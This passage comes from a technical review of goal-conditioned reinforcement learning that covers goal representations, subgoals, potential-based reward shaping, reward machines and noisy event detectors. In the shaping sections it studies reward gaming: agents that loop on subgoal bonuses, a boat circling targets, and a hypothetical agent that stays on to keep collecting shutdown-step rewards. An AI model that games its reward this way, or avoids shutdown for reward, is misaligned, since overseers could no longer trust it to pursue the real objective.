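The researchers then corrupted the exact distances in the large ant maze. In one version, nearby goals stayed in almost the right order, while the order of the farthest ones tended to be reversed. Success fell by 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with CRL, but neither drop was statistically clear. Replacing the distances with a fixed random code for each goal cell also made no noticeable difference. These agents apparently used the goal vector for little more than telling goals apart.

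This is compatible with the theory, because sufficiency guarantees only that a good policy exists, not that a network will find it easily. Even a random code that differs for every goal is sufficient for an optimal policy, since the policy could store the right action for each combination of state and code.

The description of the agent's own position did make a large difference. The ant's observation has 29 numbers, only two of which give its location. Sakib and colleagues added 256 more, the sines and cosines of 128 random combinations of those two coordinates. The table shows GCIVL's success rates in per cent in the large ant maze.

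| Goal input | Change to the rest of the network | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | None | 16 |
| Learned distances | None | 32 |
| Exact distances | None | 30 |
| Random code | None | 32 |
| Learned distances | Cross-attention | 36 |
| Exact distances | Cross-attention | 63 |
| Raw goal | Position features | 71 |
| Learned distances | Position features | 84 |

Position features also roughly doubled success in the medium humanoid maze. Sakib and colleagues do not know exactly why the features help. A wider network made no difference, and just rescaling the two coordinates cut success from 32 to 7 per cent.

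They conclude that goal representations are "saturated" in these tasks, but two of their results suggest that better distances can still help if the network can use them. With position features in place, learned distances still raised the score obtained with raw goals by 13 points. Exact distances also scored 27 points higher than learned ones when the network used cross-attention, which lets the agent's current state determine which landmark distances the network uses. The standard network instead joins the state and goal vectors end to end.

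The choice of tasks matters too. In Park and colleagues' own results for the same five mazes, GCIVL averages 49 per cent with raw goals and 51 per cent with dual goals, so Sakib and colleagues had little benefit to explain. The large gains were in manipulation, where they had no exact distances to test. They tried cross-attention on two manipulation tasks, and it made one result worse and did not improve the other. It also did not help in the point mazes, where the coordinates already make up much of the observation. They have not tested position features with camera images, and many of the confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a difference of more than five points.

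The study undermines the assumption that a more accurate goal description will by itself produce a better agent. It also suggests that some of the improvement in Lights Out may have come from a better description of the current board, since Park and colleagues used distances there to describe both the board and the goal.

### Describing the goal relative to the agent

A goal can also be easier to reach if its description depends on where the agent is. Unlike "corner A", "the corner directly ahead" applies in many places. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in two-level agents, in which a high-level policy chooses an option on the way to the goal and a low-level policy carries it out. An option is relativised if its description refers to the agent's local situation instead of a fixed place.

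Relative descriptions let an agent reuse experience. With 30 cells in the empty corridor, there are 900 combinations of current cell and goal cell, but only 95 different displacements between them. If the data contain no good example of moving from row 7 to row 9, an agent that uses displacements can learn from a move between rows 2 and 4. Wibault and colleagues express this through an error bound for an ordinary policy without levels:

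error ∝ √( |S| |G| |A| κ / ((1 − γ)³ N) )

|S|, |G| and |A| are the numbers of states, goals and actions, and N is the size of the dataset. The coefficient κ is large if the optimal policy often does things that are rare in the data. Treating similar situations as one reduces the number of combinations and can also reduce κ, because the merged situations share their examples.

The first of the two methods tested, ARLi, learns its description of options together with the low-level policy, so options that call for similar actions get similar descriptions. HIQL, the earlier method that ARLi modifies, groups options by value instead. It can therefore confuse a target three cells ahead with one three cells behind, since both are equally far away, even though they call for opposite moves. The second method, ARLe, goes further and makes the low-level value depend only on the difference between the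 target state and the current state. Moving both states by the same amount therefore does not change the value, a property called translation invariance.

Over 15 state-based OGBench tasks, the published scores average 34 per cent for ARLi and 28 for ARLe, compared with 18 for HIQL and 19 for an ordinary single-level policy. ARLi also has two value functions while HIQL has one, but a version of HIQL with two averaged 17 per cent, so the extra value function doesn't explain the gain. On a 4-by-4 button puzzle, ARLe scored 88 per cent and HIQL 49. In a giant humanoid maze, ARLi scored 49 per cent and HIQL 22.

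The single-level policy was still better on a smaller puzzle, where it scored 100 per cent, and in a maze with random teleports. ARLe did badly in a giant point maze, scoring 16 per cent against HIQL's 55. Wibault and colleagues attribute this partly to the information that displacements leave out. In the corridor, for example, moving two cells forward takes two moves in open space and four around the pillar, but ARLe's low-level value function has to rate both the same. Its low-level policy still receives the full state, so it can learn to avoid the pillar, but it learns from values that ignore obstacles.

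## Can subgoals guide an agent without changing its objective?

The two-level agents of Wibault and colleagues learned both levels from recorded behaviour. A designer can instead supply the upper level as an abstract model of the task, such as a map of rooms and doors. The agent then works in a cycle:

1. It maps its ground state to an abstract state.
2. It plans in the abstract model and takes the next abstract state on the best plan as its subgoal.
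3. A goal-conditioned policy acts in the ground environment until the abstract state changes.
4. The agent plans again from wherever it has ended up.

The low-level policy only has to learn to reach the next room, not a distant exit. But the planner may pick a subgoal that the low-level policy cannot reach, such as a room behind a locked door. If the designer rewards the agent for reaching subgoals, the agent may keep collecting that reward and never finish the task.

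### A subgoal that pays too well

Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway to an exit one step beyond it. The designer pays 1 each time the robot enters the doorway and 4 when it reaches the exit, which ends the run. The robot can also step back out of the doorway and enter again, so it can collect the 1 every two steps. With γ = 0.9, and counting from the first entry, the two plans are worth:

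finish at once: 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

loop forever: 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Looping once and then finishing is worth 1 + 0.81 × 4.6 ≈ 4.73, which also beats finishing at once. The same comparison holds at every later visit, so the robot never leaves. The designer could prevent this by raising the exit reward above about 4.74, but with γ = 0.99 the reward would have to be nearly 50.

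Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall two agents that behaved like this. One raced a boat and earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets, and did not complete the lap. The other rode a simulated bicycle and earned rewards for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination.

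### Charging for lost progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and give a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one to states nearer success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

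Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ_t γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign, when the robot enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the run never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the run does end, the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot did. The value of every action in a state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

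In the doorway example, let Φ be 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in the doorway and zero elsewhere. Entering still gives a reward of 1. Leaving in either direction now gives a penalty of about 1.11, which is discounted to exactly 1 at the time of entry because it comes one step later.

| Bonus | Finish at once | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0 |
| 1 per entry | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Potential-based | 3.6 | 0 |

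The condition on final states is easy to forget. Suppose Φ measures closeness to the exit, and falling down a stairwell beside the exit also ends the run. If the bottom of the stairwell has a potential of 10, falling in earns the robot a bonus of 9 that no later step cancels, which is more than the reward for reaching the exit.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of bonus can make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Another bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.5 per entry would make finishing worth 4.1 and looping worth 2.63, so the robot would still leave. But the designer has to know the rewards, the discount and the length of every possible loop to be sure of this.

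Shaping doesn't change the optimal policy but can make it much easier to find. If Φ were exactly V*, the best action in each state would have a shaped value of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. Computing V* requires solving the problem, but an abstract model can provide an estimate.

### An abstract plan as the potential

Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, build an agent on this idea. An expert provides a state abstraction φ and a simple model of how the abstract states connect. For each task, the agent solves the abstract model with a shortest-path algorithm and uses the result twice. The next abstract state on the best path becomes the subgoal, which the policy receives as an input. The abstract value becomes the potential:

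Φ(s) = V*_abstract(φ(s))

The agent's reward is 1 for completing the task plus a shaping term equal to the change in potential, with no separate reward for reaching a subgoal. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that if the learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy, that policy is also optimal for the original reward, however inaccurate the expert's model is. The subgoal is determined by the state and the task, so it does not restrict what the policy can do.

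They also propose using the abstraction to express preferences that the task reward leaves out, but this guarantee limits that use. In the corridor with a vase in the middle of row 6, the expert's model might give the vase's cell a high cost. The plan then goes around the vase, so early in training the subgoals and the bonuses both steer the robot around it. But the robot gets task reward only for reaching row 10, so with a discount below 1 the optimal policy from the middle column still takes the shorter route through the vase. The expert's preference can therefore influence the robot while it is learning, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal unless the designer also puts it in the reward.

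The experiments used simulated arenas in which an agent moves continuously and drags objects with a magnet. Each task took hundreds of steps and gave no reward before the end. The researchers tried two abstractions, a grid of cells and a coarser one that recorded only which room the agent was in and which objects were near it.

With the grid, the method consistently had the highest success rate for a given amount of training. It also generalized to new situations. It solved over 90 per cent of mazes with two or three walls of the test type after training on mazes with at most one. It delivered green and yellow objects 60 per cent of the time after learning to deliver red and blue ones.

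A comparison with simpler agents suggests that shaping and subgoals both contribute. An agent with the same shaping but no subgoals did as well as the full agent in a fixed U-shaped maze, but could not adapt to randomly placed lava. An agent with the same subgoals but no shaping from the abstract plan failed with even one wall of lava.

The coarse abstraction worked when an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. It did badly in the U-shaped maze and the lava arena because each is a single room, so the potential hardly changes until the agent reaches the goal. It also failed on the new colours until the researchers added the target object's position to the subgoal.

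### When the value itself becomes the reward

Using an estimate of value as a potential is safe. Paying the agent that value as a reward is not, and Marklund and colleagues show how little of it can be enough to cause trouble. They call a state that matters for its own sake a terminal goal, and one that matters only because it leads there an instrumental goal. Their example has three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0. Trying to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
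- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. The agent can stay, or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

The human wants the highest average reward per step. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) ≈ 0.97

per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1, the worst average possible.

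Although its reward is negative, the instrumental goal has a high value, because the terminal goal is one move away. If the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental goal's is about 97 and the terminal goal's about 99. Now suppose that the agent's reward mixes the true reward r with the value V*:

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

The weight β is the degree of conflation. The full definition also allows r̂ to be rescaled or shifted by a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. With β = 0.03, the specified reward at the instrumental goal rises from −1 to 1.94. Always moving on earns about 1.00 per step in the specified reward, so the best policy under that reward is to stop at the instrumental goal and earn 1.94 per step forever. This policy's true reward averages −1 per step. In this environment, stopping becomes the best policy under the specified reward once β exceeds about 0.02.

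The general theorem covers any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the conflated reward has a true average of −1. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.03, this requires M to exceed 10,000, so the proof's thresholds are far stricter than this example needs.

The theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, however slight, there is an environment in which it is disastrous. But in any one environment of this type, a small enough degree does no harm.

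The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely when the agent can't visit some high-reward states often but can often visit other states that have a high value and a reward well below average. The doorway example has a similar structure, since the exit gives a reward only once and the robot can return to the doorway any number of times.

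With V* as the potential instead, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal would gain V* − V* = 0 on every step, and the −1 would still count in full. In expectation, the true reward plus this bonus equals the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one. Knox and colleagues (2024), whom Marklund and colleagues discuss, note that an agent can safely use the optimal advantage as its reward, but their agents did poorly with a learned approximation of it. That makes sense, because the telescoping argument works for any Φ only if the bonus is an exact difference of potentials, and errors in a learned reward may not cancel around a loop.

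Values can get into a reward when a designer adds bonuses for useful steps, or when an agent learns its reward from people's choices. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that the person prefers the one with more reward. But people also consider where each clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves from the same state, the learned reward can be exactly the value function, up to a constant, if the comparisons link all the states and people weigh the future by its optimal value. In the three-state example, an agent with this learned reward stops at the instrumental goal even if M is only slightly above 1.

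Their examples from larger environments illustrate the theorem but don't test it. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also describe a hypothetical agent that is meant to shut itself down. If it gets a small reward for each step towards shutdown, it may earn the most reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

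### Subgoals the agent cannot reach

Potential-based shaping keeps a bad plan from changing the objective, but the agent may still be unable to follow the plan. Jewett and Saisubramanian found an example while designing their grid. A door did not fill its whole cell, so an agent in that cell could be on either side of it. The abstraction merged the two sides, so the planner could produce a plan that sent an agent in front of a locked door straight into the next room. They fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

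Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, give a general condition that rules out such plans. For each abstract action, there must be an option that does nearly as well in the ground environment as the abstract model predicts. The option starts when the agent enters a group of merged states and ends when the agent leaves it. From every state s where the agent might enter, it must satisfy

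h_model(C′) − h(C′ | s) ≤ β for every other abstract state C′

(1 − γ)(V_model − V(s)) ≤ α

Here h is the probability that the agent goes to C′ next, discounted for the time it takes and multiplied by 1 − γ, and V is the reward it collects before leaving. The β in this condition is unrelated to the degree of conflation. An option may do better than the model predicts, but it can only do slightly worse.

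The corridor with a pillar in row 5 meets the condition quite well. In the middle column, the pillar blocks a single forward move from row 4, but an option can sidestep first. With γ = 0.9, the option reaches row 5 with a discounted probability of 0.9 from the outer columns and 0.81 from the middle. If the model predicts 0.9, the largest shortfall is 0.09, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives β = 0.009. If a wall closed off row 5, no option would reach it and the shortfall would be 0.9.

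The predictions may also depend on the previous abstract state. This would help with the locked door, because an agent that has just come from the near room must be on the near side.

A model that predicts that the agent can never get anywhere meets the condition trivially, since every option does at least that well. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the model to be optimistic, meaning that it never underestimates what an option can achieve. If both conditions hold, options that carry out the best abstract plan lose at most

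α/(1 − γ)² + βn/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′))

compared with the optimal ground policy, where n is the number of abstract states and γ′ is the discount in the abstract model. This loss is in the original reward, so following the subgoals doesn't replace the objective. As with earlier bounds of this type, the number can be uninformative. For the pillar corridor with 10 rows and both discounts at 0.9, the bound is 90, although no policy could earn more than 10 with rewards of at most 1 per step. The actual loss is zero, because sidestepping in row 4 is as quick as any other route.

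Their algorithm, RARL, takes the abstraction as given and learns the options from experience. Each option maximises the task reward inside its group of states, subject to reaching the next group about as often as the model predicts. The subgoal is a constraint, so the agent has no bonus to collect repeatedly. If an option earns less than the model predicted, RARL lowers the model's reward and plans again. Cipollone and colleagues prove that RARL finds a near-optimal policy after a polynomial number of samples. However, it cannot change which states the abstraction merges, so it could not have separated the two sides of the door in the locked-door case.

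### Learning to reject impossible targets

Some planners have no expert's map and use a neural network to generate possible future states as targets. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies what happens when these networks generate states that the agent can't reach. He tests this in a grid game where the agent must collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before fighting a monster. The agent can't drop either item, and stepping into lava ends the run.

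Some generated targets are impossible from anywhere, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. Once it holds the sword, for example, it can't reach a state where it has the shield but no sword. For one planner, Skipper, about 3 per cent of the generated targets were impossible and about 5 per cent were out of reach from the agent's current state.

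Even a few impossible targets can spoil a plan, because the agent may wrongly estimate that one of them offers a shortcut to the monster. Hindsight relabelling can hide the error, because it gives the agent no practice with goals it can't reach.

Zhao adds a second network, an evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from state s to target g. It learns from each step the agent takes, by the rule

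D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. D is zero once the agent arrives and infinite if the run ends somewhere else. If the agent can never reach g, no path ends in a zero, so repeated updates push the estimate up to the top of its range. The agent can then reject the target.

The evaluator must be trained on examples of failure as well as success. In Zhao's main version, half of the training targets come from the same run as the state. A quarter come from other runs of the same task, so a state from a run where the agent found the sword first can be paired with a target from a run where it found the shield first. The generating network produces the last quarter, which include the permanently impossible ones.

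With the evaluator, Skipper chose impossible subgoals much less often and did better on new layouts of the game. LEAP, a planner that commits to a whole chain of subgoals, also improved. A single impossible subgoal makes such a chain fail, and LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that Zhao reports its results on an 8-by-8 one. The evaluator also helped Dyna, an agent that learns from imagined single steps, by discarding steps to states the agent could not reach in one move. The main results are averages over 20 training runs, but all come from small grid worlds, where Zhao could compute the true distances and check the evaluator against them.

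The evaluator estimates only whether the agent can reach a target. In the corridor, it would correctly accept "row 6, with the vase broken" as a subgoal, because the robot can easily reach that state.

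## Do symbolic descriptions make objectives easier to specify?

The designer has to protect the vase, because an evaluator like Zhao's won't. So far, designers have mostly had to do this by assigning numbers to states and moves. The alternative is to write the objective in symbols such as "vase broken" or "in row 10" and let a program turn that description into rewards. The case for this is strongest if some objectives can't be expressed by assigning numbers to single steps.

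### What a reward on single steps can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current move, can convey. They considered three ways a designer might define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be worth the same and more than any other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
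- a ranking of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or at least reach the subgoal within 20"

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, and an ordering over trajectories. It proves that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Its main example has two states and two actions, and the agent may take either action in the first state but must take the other in the second. In a corridor version, a robot passes two light switches and can press or skip each one, and the designer wants exactly one lamp on at the end. The robot's state records which switch it is at but not what it did at the first one, so the reward for pressing the second switch cannot depend on whether the first lamp is on.

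Let p be the reward for pressing the first switch and q the reward for pressing the second, with nothing for skipping. The four policies are worth:

| First switch | Second switch | Lamps on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | 2 | p + γq |
| Press | Skip | 1 | p |
| Skip | Press | 1 | γq |
| Skip | Skip | 0 | 0 |

q must be negative for "press, skip" to beat "press, press", but positive for "skip, press" to beat "skip, skip". No reward can satisfy both conditions, because the right choice at the second switch depends on whether the first lamp is on, which the state doesn't record. If it did, the designer could give a reward of 1 for the correct choice at the second switch.

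Some tasks become expressible if acceptable policies must score higher than the others but need not score equally. For example, to express "at most one lamp on", a penalty of 1 per press makes "press, press" the worst of the four policies, although the robot will then prefer to leave both lamps off.

Abel and colleagues also give a fast way to find out whether a reward exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. Every requirement on values is therefore a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

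1. Compute the weights for each acceptable policy.
2. Compute them for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Use linear programming to look for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat all these neighbours by the largest possible margin.
4. Return the rewards if the margin is positive. Otherwise, report that no suitable reward exists.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and similar algorithms handle the two kinds of ranking. In tests on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, some sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting tested. Inexpressible sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

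The algorithm is of limited use to a designer because it takes a list of acceptable policies as input. Even the 30-cell corridor has 4³⁰ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁸, and anyone who can pick out the acceptable ones has already largely specified the objective. A reward found this way may also fail in other environments. Abel and colleagues prove that even when several environments share the same states and actions, and the task can be expressed by a reward in each, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

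### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies memory, like the extra bit the light switches needed, in a form that a person can read. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A common test for them is OfficeWorld, a 12-by-9 grid with a coffee machine, an office and decorations (here, plants).

Suppose the task is to fetch coffee, then go to the office, and never step on the plants. The designer first chooses propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. Here they are "coffee", "office" and "plant", each true when the robot enters a cell of that kind. The machine then needs four states of its own: "no coffee", "has coffee", "done" and "failed". It starts in "no coffee" and changes state according to these rules:

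| Machine state | What is true | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Plant | Failed | −1 |
| Has coffee | Office | Done | 1 |
| Has coffee | Plant | Failed | −1 |
| Either | None of the above | No change | 0 |

The run ends in "done" or "failed". A labelling function L connects the machine to the world by listing the propositions that are true on each move. If u is the machine's state, one step of the process is

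u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)) and r = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′))

where δ_u and δ_r are the next-state and reward columns of the table.

Entering the office earns 1 with coffee and nothing without it, so the reward depends on more than the robot's cell and move. Adding the reward machine's state u makes the reward Markov over pairs (s, u). The 108 cells and two nonterminal machine states give 216 pairs, and any standard algorithm can learn a policy over them. If the robot is next to the office with coffee, its position is worth 1. If it has no coffee, and the coffee machine is four moves away and five moves from the office, it must make nine moves. With γ = 0.9, the position is then worth 0.9⁸, about 0.43, and the best first move is away from the office.

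Merging the two machine states would therefore lose value, even if the robot could see its exact cell. Unlike the state abstractions in earlier sections, a reward machine adds distinctions that the environment's state lacks, but only those that the task needs. Its memory is finite, so it cannot check that a robot has delivered as many letters as it collected if the number of letters has no limit.

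### Formulas that apply in more than one place

Designers can also write such tasks in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which computer scientists also use to verify systems. It adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "X p" means that p holds at the next step, "F p" that it holds eventually, "G p" that it always holds, and "p U q" that p holds until q does. The coffee task is

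(not plant) U (coffee and ((not plant) U office))

A program can track the robot's progress by rewriting the formula after each step to leave only the unfinished part. When the robot reaches the coffee machine, the formula shrinks to "(not plant) U office". Entering the office then makes it true, and stepping on a plant makes it false. The remaining formula plays the same role as the state of a reward machine, and for many formulas a program can build the machine automatically.

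The formula doesn't refer to a grid, a map or a robot, so the designer can reuse it in any building that has detectors for the same three propositions. A reward written for particular cells, by contrast, has to change when someone moves the coffee machine. But a policy trained in one building may well be useless in the next, even though the formula still describes the task.

Researchers have also trained policies that accept new formulas in a familiar environment. LTL2Action, which Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues published in 2021, encodes the remaining formula with a graph neural network and feeds the encoding to the policy. It can follow formulas not seen in training, but it needs correct labels at every step. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues extended the method to remove that requirement in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026). They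 tested their agent in a Minecraft-like grid and a continuous navigation task, both seen as images. They report that it did nearly as well on unseen formulas as an agent with the true labels, and clearly beat a 2020 method by Yen-Ling Kuo and colleagues, the only earlier one they know of that handles new formulas without being given the labels.

These results cover a narrow form of generalisation, because the new tasks used the same propositions, kind of images and rules of movement as the training tasks. The formulas specified several sequences of events in parallel, or one sequence while avoiding some event. The method also requires formulas that a finite run can satisfy. "Fetch coffee without stepping on a plant" qualifies, but "never step on a plant" alone does not, because the robot could still break that rule after any finite run.

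### When the event detectors are wrong

So far, this section has assumed that the labelling function is always right. In a simulator it can be, because a program can look up whether the robot's cell contains a plant. A real robot has to infer this from its sensors. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that loses reward for running a red light. Slush on the lens, glare or a truck in front may prevent the car from telling whether the light is red.

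They model this as a problem with a hidden part. The world's state and the machine's state together determine the reward, but the agent cannot observe the machine's state because that depends on the true labels. Before their study, researchers had three main ways to deal with this:

- **Thresholding.** A detector estimates the probability of each proposition, and the agent treats anything at 50 per cent or more as true.
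- **Independent belief updating.** The agent keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it at every step, as if each detector reading were fresh evidence.
- **A recurrent policy.** The agent ignores the machine and learns to act from its whole history.

Li and colleagues tested the first two in a small mining game. A robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, and arriving without gold ends the run with no reward. Each movement carries a penalty of 0.05, but digging has no penalty. The robot can't tell whether it has found gold and has only an estimated probability that each square contains it.

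With independent belief updating, the robot usually dug repeatedly in the same square. If it gives a square a 30 per cent chance of containing gold, then after one dig it believes with 30 per cent probability that it has some. After five digs this rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The true probability is still 30 per cent, because either every dig in that square produces gold or none does, so the extra digs raised the robot's estimate of its progress without any real progress. Thresholding coped with small errors but failed whenever an error pushed a square's estimated probability over 50 per cent. Belief updating was much more robust when it counted repeated digs in one square as a single piece of evidence.

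Better detectors don't always solve the problem. In a second task, a household robot must make sure that three chores are done, each of which has a one-third chance of being done already. The robot can't check them from outside the kitchen, so even the best possible detector gives each chore a probability of one third at every step. An agent that treats these readings as independent becomes more confident just by waiting. After 10 steps, it assigns a probability of about 95 per cent to all three chores being done, when the true figure is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent.

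In a third task, a car must drive through an intersection, collect a package and drive back without crossing a red light. The car can only see forwards. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding will treat it as green whenever the car cannot see it. Li and colleagues predicted that this would encourage the car to reverse through the intersection instead of waiting.

They address this by estimating the machine's state directly. A recurrent network takes the history of observations and actions and outputs a probability for each machine state. The policy receives these probabilities in place of the true state. Because the network learns from whole histories, it can learn that a second dig in the same square adds nothing and that waiting outside a kitchen doesn't wash the dishes.

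In image-based versions of the kitchen and traffic tasks, averaged over eight runs, this agent did about as well as one given the true machine state. Thresholding failed completely in the traffic task, independent updating failed completely in the kitchen task, and the recurrent policy did poorly in both. However, the network learns by comparing its predictions with the true machine states, so someone must supply correct labels during training, even if the agent doesn't need them afterwards.

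### Learning the machine from noisy events

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents Prob-IRM, a method for learning a reward machine when the labels contain errors. It assumes each detector's error rates are known and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much to trust a reading.

That can be surprisingly little when an event is rare. The team's 2026 follow-up gives an example with coffee machines in 2 of 108 cells and a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the detector fires, the probability of coffee is

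(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

False alarms from the 106 other cells make up the remaining 35 per cent.

Prob-IRM then alternates between learning a machine and learning a policy:

1. The agent acts and records the probability of every proposition at each step.
2. The method samples several definite histories from these probabilities. A reading of 0.65 becomes "coffee" in about two thirds of them.
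3. A logic-learning program called ILASP looks for a small machine that accepts the successful histories and rejects the failed ones. It may ignore some histories if explaining them would make the machine too complicated.
4. The agent trains with this machine until the machine's predictions about how runs end become too poor. The method then learns a new machine.

In 2024 the team tested Prob-IRM on three OfficeWorld tasks, with noise only in the detectors for the first event or events. At the three noise levels, a positive reading was correct 90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time. Prob-IRM agents often performed as well as agents given handwritten reward machines, except at the highest noise level when fetching coffee and mail, and at the two highest levels when visiting four locations in order. With noise in every detector, the coffee task became impractical at a much lower noise level. Experiments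 did not finish within 24 hours when positive readings were correct 50 per cent of the time, and the team put the practical limit at about 75 per cent.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replaced the table of action values with a neural network policy. This let them add a continuous game in which the agent must touch moving balls in a given order of colours. Prob-IRM performed almost as well as a handwritten reward machine in nearly all the tasks, with detector readings that were correct 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. The exception was again the four-location task at 80 per cent, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An earlier method that trusted every reading usually did well without noise but much worse with it. A recurrent policy never reliably solved the office tasks.

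Performance still suffers on long tasks. At 80 per cent, it was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each required event has an 80 per cent chance of being recorded correctly, a whole sequence of three is right about half the time and a sequence of five about a third of the time, even without false alarms elsewhere. The program that learns the machine then has few error-free examples. It also becomes slow, taking 27 per cent of the running time on average, and up to 75 per cent, for the four-location task at 80 per cent.

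One result shows that a machine has to suit its detectors. When all the relevant detectors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with learned machines did better than agents with the correct handwritten one. The handwritten machine had a direct transition from "no coffee" to "done", for maps where the coffee machine is in the office. This transition is harmless with perfect labels, but with noisy ones there is a small chance at every step that both detectors fire wrongly. The belief that the task is done therefore gradually rises, and the run may end early. With the learned machines, this false belief grew more slowly.

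Prob-IRM still updates its beliefs as if readings were independent, the flaw Li and colleagues found. If the robot stays in one cell while the coffee detector keeps giving the same reading, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65 to 88 and then 96 per cent, without any new information. Parac and colleagues report that the independence assumption made little difference in their experiments, but those tasks may not have rewarded waiting the way the kitchen task does.

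A learned machine can also leave out part of the task. Suppose the task is to get coffee and then reach the office, and the only way into the office is through the coffee room. Reaching the office is then enough to separate successful histories from failures, so the method, which favours small machines, will drop the coffee step. The resulting objective fits all the data, but it is wrong once the office has a second door, because the agent can then reach the office without getting coffee.

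### Learning the symbols

Prob-IRM needs detectors for its propositions, though they can be noisy. In one of the 2026 experiments, the detectors were simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random runs. Their average F1 scores, which combine missed events and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations detector, which is needed for "never step on the plants". With these detectors, even agents that had the correct handwritten machine did not reach the best performance, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse than those agents.

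Neural reward machines, which Elena Umili and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn the symbol detectors from the outcomes of runs. The designer provides a formula, and a program turns it into a reward machine. A network looks at each image and outputs a probability for every symbol. The machine uses these probabilities to update its state and predict the reward. Training sends any prediction error back through the machine's transitions to the network and adjusts the symbol probabilities at each step.

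Suppose the robot earns −1 in a run that the network has labelled "coffee" and then "office". The formula allows that outcome only if the robot stepped on a plant, so the update raises the probability of "plant" somewhere in the run. The network can learn where from many runs, though not from a single one.

This works poorly for a single task with rare rewards, because the agent receives little information about most symbols. Pannacci and colleagues found that training on many formulas together provides enough information, because a symbol that hardly matters in one formula may decide the outcome of another. Their agent learns its detectors and its policy from the same experience, which let it follow unseen formulas without true labels. They assume that exactly one symbol applies at each step, so the network only chooses one label per image.

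All three approaches remove some of the manual work, but each still depends on correct information during training:

| Method | Machine or formula | Event detectors | Correct information needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Given | Not needed after training | The true machine state at each step |
| Prob-IRM | Learned | Given, with known error rates | Whether each run ended, and whether it succeeded |
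| Pannacci and colleagues | Given | Learned | The reward for each run |

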